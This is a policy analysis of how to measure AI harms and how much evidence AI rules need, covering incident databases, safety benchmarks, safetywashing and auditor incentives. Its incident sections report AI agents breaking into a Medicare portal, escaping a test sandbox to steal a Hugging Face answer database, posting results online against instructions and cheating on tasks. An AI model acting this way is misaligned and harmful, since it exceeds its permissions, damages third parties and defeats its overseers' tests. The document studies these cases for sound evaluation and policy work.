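A second, separate list can reveal the problem. Suppose insurers received claims for 200 incidents in the first year, and 20 of these were also in the database. The database then held 10% of the insurers' cases, so its 100 records represent about 1,000 incidents. In the second year insurers received 160 claims, of which 40, or 25%, were in the database, so its 200 records represent about 800 incidents. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a later catch.

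The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents probably appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Comparisons between years are still useful if that error stays about the same.

Press attention is harder to correct for. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's cases into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage over time and others a shrinking one. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If 10 of 100 stories concern child safety and 20 concern cyberattacks, tripling the cyberattack stories lowers child safety's share from 10% to 7%, even though the number of child safety stories stays the same.

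### The incidents of 2026 as data

Some of the incidents that matter most for safety are also recorded late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government emails. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

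| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 23 September | The prime minister spoke about it publicly | 96 |

The agency did not see the email until the next afternoon, because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

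The July attack on Hugging Face became known much faster. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

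In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the breach only by reviewing old records, and the Australian agency learned of it from OpenAI. Without that review, the breach might never have entered any database. Transformer reports that in another case, an unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results on GitHub. OpenAI told the public at least ten weeks later, though it may have known much earlier.

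Delays like these can make a useless rule look effective. Suppose 100 incidents happen every quarter, and developers find 60 of them by the end of that quarter and 90 by the end of the next. A rule takes effect on 1 July, and an evaluator counts the known incidents on 30 September. The count is 90 for April to June and 60 for July to September, an apparent fall of a third, although the true number has not changed.

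The evaluator can avoid this by giving each quarter the same time for discovery and comparing the 60 incidents known on 30 June with the 60 known on 30 September. This comparison fails if the rule also makes developers search harder, because they would then find more incidents within the quarter. Each record should therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer found it and when the public heard about it. The evaluator should also save a dated copy of the database, since editors keep adding and merging old cases.

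Legally required reports may not fill the gap. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, says the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. If so, a count of these reports could have been zero in a year when AI agents broke into another company's systems.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how dangerous AI was per use. Suppose a chatbot is involved in 40 frauds in a year when people hold 1 billion conversations with it, and in 60 the next year, when they hold 3 billion. The number of frauds rises by half, but the rate falls from 40 to 20 per billion conversations.

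The best measure depends on the rule. A rule that makes developers improve their safeguards should reduce harm per use, so the rate is more useful. An access restriction works partly by reducing use. If it halves both conversations and frauds, the number of frauds per conversation stays the same, even though the restriction has prevented half the frauds. The evaluator should then look at the total number of frauds and check whether the users went elsewhere.

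AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* starts from the example of US aviation, where the law requires the industry to report incidents. Aviation authorities also know how many flights there were. An AI developer knows how many requests its service handled and how many tasks its agents attempted, but it has no general duty to publish these figures. Cloud companies know about some of the use of the open-weight models they host. Nobody knows how often people run downloaded models on their own machines.

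In the Medicare case, the closest figure to a denominator is OpenAI's statement that its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This figure is too vague to calculate a rate, and it probably includes many runs that could not have done any damage. Suppose a review of 2 billion runs finds 10 break-ins, or 5 per billion. If only 20 million of those runs had an internet connection, the relevant rate is 1 in 2 million, which is 100 times higher.

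Developers should also report how thoroughly they searched for incidents. If a company checks a random 1% of its runs and finds 3 break-ins, it has probably had about 300. If it checks a random 10% the next year and finds 12, it has probably had about 120. The number found has quadrupled, but the estimated total has fallen by more than half. The first year's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, though, because it is based on only 3 cases.

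### What a safety score measures

Test scores avoid the problems of reporting and delay because testers can put the same questions to every model on the same day. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type.

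Both are needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. One of the five tests is a version of Scale AI's FORTRESS. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* gives results for several older models on scales from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Model | Risk from harmful requests | Needless refusal of harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
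| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and a single score can hide this trade-off. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If refusing harmful requests counted double, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80. So would a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%, though it would help with two and a half times as many harmful requests. An evaluator should therefore ask for both rates.

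Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' services but runs open-weight models itself without additional filters. This is a fair imitation of what an attacker would face, and it means the gap between open and closed models reflects the developers' filters as well as the models.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now. It uses a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies also build AI models, so they have an interest in how the index defines harm.

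A test of refusals could not have predicted the Medicare breach, because the agent did the damage while carrying out a harmless task, research on medical spending. A model that accepts such a task gets full marks. Artificial Analysis plans to add tests for harmful actions by agents in a later version.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to measuring this kind of behaviour. One of its 17 tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, with open-weight models doing worst. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

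Gray Swan also estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about biological weapons to Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the estimate was 6.2%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.938²⁰). The true figure could be higher, because attackers learn from failures, or lower, because a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks.

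Similar names can also mislead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices, including how much information they share, and does not test models.

### Scores that rise with general ability

New models usually score better than old ones on most tests, so a safety score may rise after a rule takes effect because models have improved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models on those tests. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse.

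| Safety test | What it checks | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Three sets of jailbreak attacks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
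| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked ability. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA resembles another ability test. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a developer presents gains on such tests as progress on safety.

The correlations come from only 26 models, so they are imprecise. For the jailbreak set with a correlation of −31%, the 95% interval runs from roughly −60% to +10%, so abler models may resist those attacks less well or about equally well. A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But the score would have risen without the rule, so the rise doesn't show that the rule worked.

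An evaluator can adjust safety scores for gains in ability. Suppose a truthfulness score rises from 60 to 72 after a law takes effect, while ability rises by 5 points. If earlier models gained 2 points of truthfulness for each point of ability, 10 of the 12 points would be expected without the law, so at most 2 could be due to it.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this analysis with current models. Some tests have since stopped being useful for another reason. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which collects AI test results, marks two common safety tests, *SimpleSafetyTests* (100 blunt requests about severe harms) and *XSTest* (450 prompts that check for needless refusals), as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the models well. A rule could hardly improve a score that is already near the top, so an evaluator who relied on these tests would probably find no effect.

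*Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows why the choice of test matters too. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70–75% of questions on hazardous chemistry. When researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with less than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have rated the two as equally dangerous.

### When a score is good enough

Whether a score is an acceptable proxy depends on the claim it is used to support. Attacking a developer's new filter directly tests the claim that it blocks requests about pathogens, provided that the testers use the same product as the public and questions the developer has not seen. When a government claims that its rule has reduced harm, a score is an acceptable proxy only if it predicts harm.

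Developers have the data to check whether a model's safety score predicts misuse. For each version of a model, they could compare the score with the number of confirmed cases of misuse per million requests. If versions with better scores had less misuse than equally able versions with worse ones, an evaluator could use the score with some confidence. The developers would have to find the cases by some means other than the filter, such as police reports or random checks of conversations, because otherwise a weak filter would look good on both measures.

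Even a validated score can become a poor measure of safety once a rule depends on it. If a regulator sets a minimum refusal rate, developers may train their models on questions like those in the test without making the models harder to misuse in other ways. The laboratory trials of uplift are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure what people can do with a model.

### When nothing has happened

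The worst harms are so rare that a rule may be in force for years without one occurring. Supporters can then say that the rule worked and critics that it was unnecessary, because the absence of harm is consistent with both claims.

The rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives

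p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true probability is about 3/n. Suppose an AI agent completes 1,500 test runs without breaking into anything. Its break-in rate could still be as high as 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a year, the test results are compatible with up to 20,000 break-ins a year. To show that the rate is below one a year, the developer would need 30 million runs without a break-in.

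The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone notices every event. If monitors miss half of the break-ins, the limit doubles to 6/n. OpenAI's June records would have seemed to show no Medicare breach until the company reviewed them.

By the same reasoning, ten years without a catastrophe show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. The table compares a rule that has no effect with one that halves the risk, for a catastrophe expected once in 20 years.

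| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the rule is useless | Chance if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 88% |
| 10 | 61% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |

An official who thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only 56% confident that the rule works after 10 years without a catastrophe, and 82% confident after 60. If exactly one catastrophe happened in the first 10 years, the official's confidence should fall only from 50% to about 39%.

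Evaluators can learn faster from small incidents that share a cause with severe ones. *AI Incident Collection*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends collecting data on frequent minor problems as well as rare severe ones. Agents that break out of test environments are a plausible example, since the same weakness might let a model copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control. If recorded escapes fell from 40 a year to 20 after a rule took effect, and developers searched equally hard in both years, the drop would probably not be due to chance.

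A drop in escapes would not by itself show that a rule makes catastrophe less likely. The rule might stop careless escapes, which leave obvious traces, but do nothing about a model that hides what it has done. It might also have no effect on catastrophes that begin differently, such as a person using a model to make a weapon.

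## How much proof to ask for before and after a rule is adopted

A clean record proves little about rare harms, so a government that insists on that kind of proof will never adopt a rule against catastrophes. If it asks for no proof, though, it may adopt burdensome rules that protect nobody. Since 2024, researchers have argued over how much evidence AI rules should need, mostly under the heading of "evidence-based AI policy."

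### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, prompted Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers to issue a statement, *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They wrote that the evidence of risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy", and warned that major legislation could otherwise do more harm than good.

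In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Another is that researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and they can't measure a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

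Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. These examples show that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling. By 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas the evidence on AI catastrophes is thin.

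Casper and colleagues base their proposal on the difference between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers work, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the UK and the US had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since legislated on some of the others.

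On this distinction, an access restriction that a government imposes is a substantive rule, and a disclosure rule is a process rule.

The two sides then moved closer together. In July 2025, all 17 signatories of the 2024 statement and three others published an article in *Science* on how policy can help produce evidence faster. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance. He called for more transparency about how companies reduce risks, outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues ask for much the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues that careful policy can speed up scientific understanding.

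The remaining disagreement is mainly about substantive rules and how small the downsides of process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register models practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but not for every disclosure rule. Report cards on heart surgery, for example, seem to have led surgeons to avoid sicker patients.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two approaches that may ease the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when evidence of a danger appears. The other is to put the burden of proof on developers by requiring evidence of safety before release.

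A 2024 commentary in Transformer recommends the first approach, often called if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the developer must have protection Y in place. People who disagree about whether X will ever happen can still agree on the commitment, which places little burden on developers if X never happens. The commentary proposes that governments require developers to write and keep such commitments, without dictating the contents. Waiting to legislate until a model crosses the line could add another 24 months of delay. The weakness is that the approach depends on detecting X, which is harder when models can recognise tests.

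### When a rule is worth its cost

How much proof a rule needs depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. A rule is worth adopting if

p × s × H > C

- p is the probability that the harm happens without the rule.
- s is the share of that risk the rule prevents, after subtracting any harm it moves elsewhere.
- H is the size of the harm.
- C is the cost of the rule, including lost research and lost sales.

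Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals will use a new model next year in an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. The table compares three invented rules. The last column gives C / (s × H), the lowest probability of harm at which each rule is worth its cost.

| Rule | Cost | Share prevented | Expected harm prevented | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $2 million | 2% | $4 million | 1% |
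| Restricted release for a year | $40 million | 30% | $60 million | 1.3% |
| Ban on all such models | $2 billion | 60% | $120 million | 33% |

The reporting duty and the restricted release are worth their cost even though the attack will probably never happen, but the ban is not. If "a high evidentiary standard" means that the harm must be likely, the standard is therefore reasonable for the ban and unreasonable for the restricted release.

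The threshold is useful when people cannot agree on a probability or doubt that anyone can estimate one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% will disagree about the restricted release, but both should reject the ban.

Public arguments tend to focus on p, while evaluations of rules mostly provide evidence about s. If attackers can easily switch to another model, the restricted release might prevent only 10% of the risk instead of 30%. Its expected benefit would then drop to $20 million, half its cost, even if everyone agreed that the danger was real.

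The formula also shows why information can be worth paying for. Suppose an official thinks the restricted release is equally likely to prevent 30% of the risk or none of it. The expected benefit is $30 million, which is less than the restriction costs, so the official should reject it. Now suppose a reporting duty costing $2 million would reveal in time whether the restriction works. The official would adopt it only if it does, which gives a 50% chance of gaining $20 million, or $10 million on average. The duty is therefore worth $8 million more than it costs, even if it prevents no harm directly. This is the best argument for the rules that Casper and colleagues propose, but it holds only if the reports are informative enough to change a decision.

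The calculation treats a 2% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million. Many people would pay more than $200 million to avoid such a risk, which lowers all the thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option for severe harms, but that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. A counterproductive precaution has a negative s in the formula, so no value of H can justify it.

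### When a decision cannot be undone

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, whereas a government can lift a restriction. This difference matters when more evidence is expected. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights now or test the model for six months first. Publishing now would bring $300 million of benefits over the model's life, and publishing after the tests would bring $240 million. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause $4 billion of harm. The tests would reveal whether it is dangerous.

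| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$300 million | −$3,700 million | +$100 million |
| Test first | +$240 million | $0 (not published) | +$228 million |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | +$300 million | −$340 million | +$268 million |

Testing first is much better than publishing now, because it keeps open the option of not publishing. A simple comparison of benefits and harms would still favour publishing now, because its average result is positive. The last row shows the result if the developer could recall the weights after six months, having gained $60 million and caused a tenth of the harm. Publishing at once would then be the best choice. A developer that offers a model only through its own service is in roughly this position, which is one reason to ask for more evidence of safety before publishing weights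 than before launching a service.

The value of waiting depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch. If they caught only four in ten, the average result of testing first would fall to about $115 million, barely better than publishing now. Waiting also achieves little if another developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

Restrictions are not fully reversible either. Scientists did not seem to make up the research they lost while Celera controlled the genes it had sequenced. Officials may also be slow to lift a restriction, as the reviewers of wartime secrecy orders were. Even a restriction that is easy to lift under the rules may last for years unless something forces a decision.

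### How medicine grades evidence

Doctors also have to act on incomplete evidence, and panels that write treatment guidelines commonly use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to describe how strong that evidence is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) mentions GRADE as an example of other fields' more mature processes for deciding which evidence is credible.

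A GRADE panel rates the evidence for each outcome separately:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low one. The panel lowers the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem: bias in how researchers ran the studies, results that disagree, too little data, signs that researchers left disappointing results unpublished, or indirectness (the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question). The panel can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if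 the effect is very large (usually at least a doubling or halving) or grows with the dose.

By these rules, the original Los Angeles study of hygiene grades would have rated low at best, because it was observational and a 20% fall is too small to raise the rating. Officials who cited the study might have been more cautious if someone had published that rating beside the result.

The claim that an access restriction improves safety combines several claims. A panel would probably rate them roughly as follows.

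| Claim | Best evidence | Reasons for the rating | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models help novices do laboratory work needed for an attack | The Active Site trial | Starts at high. Down two levels because the interval runs from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling, and one because the models are out of date and the tasks are stand-ins | Very low |
| Restricting a model reduces outside research on it | Celera's contract and DuPont's mice | Starts at low. Down one level because the studies are about biology, not AI | Very low |
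| Restricting a model reduces attacks | No study | Nothing to rate | None |

A very low rating does not mean a claim is false. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, which depends on benefits, harms, costs and what patients want. Its guidance discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence but allows exceptions, such as for a treatment that may save someone who would otherwise die. Similarly, under the decision rule above, a large H can justify action when the evidence is poor.

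GRADE suits treatments that doctors give to thousands of patients. A rule against a catastrophe expected once in 20 years could never get a high rating for its effect on catastrophes, however well it worked. A government that required moderate certainty for every rule would reject protection against the rarest and worst harms. It could reasonably require moderate certainty for the earlier steps, such as whether a safeguard withstands skilled attackers, because testers can measure those directly.

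### Rules built to be evaluated

A government can adopt a rule on weak evidence and still insist on better evidence later, but only if officials plan the evaluation before the rule takes effect. For example, if a government requires AI developers to check the identity of every business account that uses a model's advanced hacking functions, officials would need to plan how to evaluate that requirement before it takes effect.

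The law or its guidance would specify in advance the main outcome, such as the share of accounts with confirmed abuse within six months, and how far it must fall to justify keeping the rule. Otherwise supporters can pick whichever measure improved, much as the first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban highlighted the one kind of output that fell.

**Phased coverage.** Developers could check a random half of existing accounts in January and the rest in July. Delaying the second half leaves the public no less safe than before the rule, because those accounts already have access. If 2% of unchecked accounts were involved in abuse and the checks halved that rate, about 2,300 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Investigators would also have to look for abusers who moved to unchecked accounts.

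An expiry date would end the rule after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed it. This achieves little if renewal is routine, as it can be for American secrecy orders, so renewal should require a published evaluation. The legislature also has to decide what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Renewal is the better default when the rule imposes a small burden and targets a severe harm, while expiry is better when the burden is large and the harm is moderate.

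Developers would keep records of abuse from before the rule and give independent researchers access to them, with personal details removed. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted versions of safety documents and regulators the full ones. They also point out that companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because opponents in a lawsuit can use the documents. Voluntary records are therefore likely to be incomplete, so a rule should specify what developers must record.

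Phasing in a rule in random order is harder to defend when officials strongly suspect that the delay will cause deaths. But governments often introduce rules in stages because they lack inspectors, as King County did with its restaurants, and choosing the order by lottery costs almost nothing. Most AI rules cover too few developers to randomise by company, so officials have to randomise accounts, models, tests or auditors instead.

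### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most relevant precedent for AI audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, a court there began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

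Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, on average 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
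3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to report falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than choosing better auditors.

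About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged independent measurements at factories in both groups. Pollution was modestly lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, in the factories under the new rules. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the factories.

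The trial measured the rule's effect on pollution, which is a much closer measure of harm than the number of audits, though less direct than illness. Its main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue, however, that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone, for instance, would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. The results also may not apply where the regulator rarely punishes anyone.

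Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, attributes the adoption partly to the regulator's involvement from the start and to agreement among factories, auditors and officials that the old system did not work.

AI developers usually choose and pay the outside testers who examine their models, which creates a similar conflict of interest. A comparable reform would require developers to pay into a common fund, have a public body assign testers at random, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. An evaluator could randomly decide which tests go to assigned testers and which go to testers chosen by the developer. If the testers chosen by developers wrongly passed 29% of their tests and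 the assigned testers wrongly passed 6%, about 50 tests in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Twelve developers could supply enough tests within a year.

The repeat checks would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. Engineers measure a pollutant by a standard procedure, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites doubts about whether attempts to break a model's safeguards give reproducible results. The findings depend on who the testers are, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use, so two honest teams may disagree. The organisers would first need to have several teams test the same model to learn how much disagreement is normal. A regulator would also need the power to act on a bad result, and few have it. The report also notes that there is no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

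### Evidence from interested parties

Much of the evidence on AI safety comes from people who gain or lose from the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which undercut the two companies' prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that regulators could let the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the warnings suspicious. Von Thun and Loke also think the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

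A warning is weaker evidence when it comes from a company that would profit from it, though it may still be true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's open model is dangerous, and a competitor warns that it is. The competitor would give this warning 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because it gains customers either way. The official should raise the probability only to about 28%. If the warning came from an independent tester who was just as likely to report a real danger but raised false alarms only 10% of the time, the probability should rise to about 70%.

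Opponents of restrictions have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had company roles it did not disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI start-ups. The statement's website later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The 2025 article in *Science* does list its authors' company roles. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, lead the search for scientific consensus, but companies fund the conference and help run it. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can manage this problem.

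*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that organisations and individuals sent to US agencies about AI, and found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. This was a test of one version of the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses and about eight times as many research articles. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of it, and more than half of those 38 were civil society groups or universities.

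Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through public comments alone, and note that companies have more influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Citations are also only a proxy for evidence. A company that describes what its own records show about misuse may cite nothing and still give the regulator information that no university could provide.

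Regulators need the inside information that interested parties have, so ignoring those parties would be a mistake. Regulators can ask for the underlying data and have someone without a stake repeat the analysis. They can also give more weight to evidence that runs against the interests of whoever supplies it, such as a developer's report of a break-in involving its own model. When a developer asks for a restriction on rivals, regulators can ask whether it would accept the same test, with the same pass mark, for its own models.
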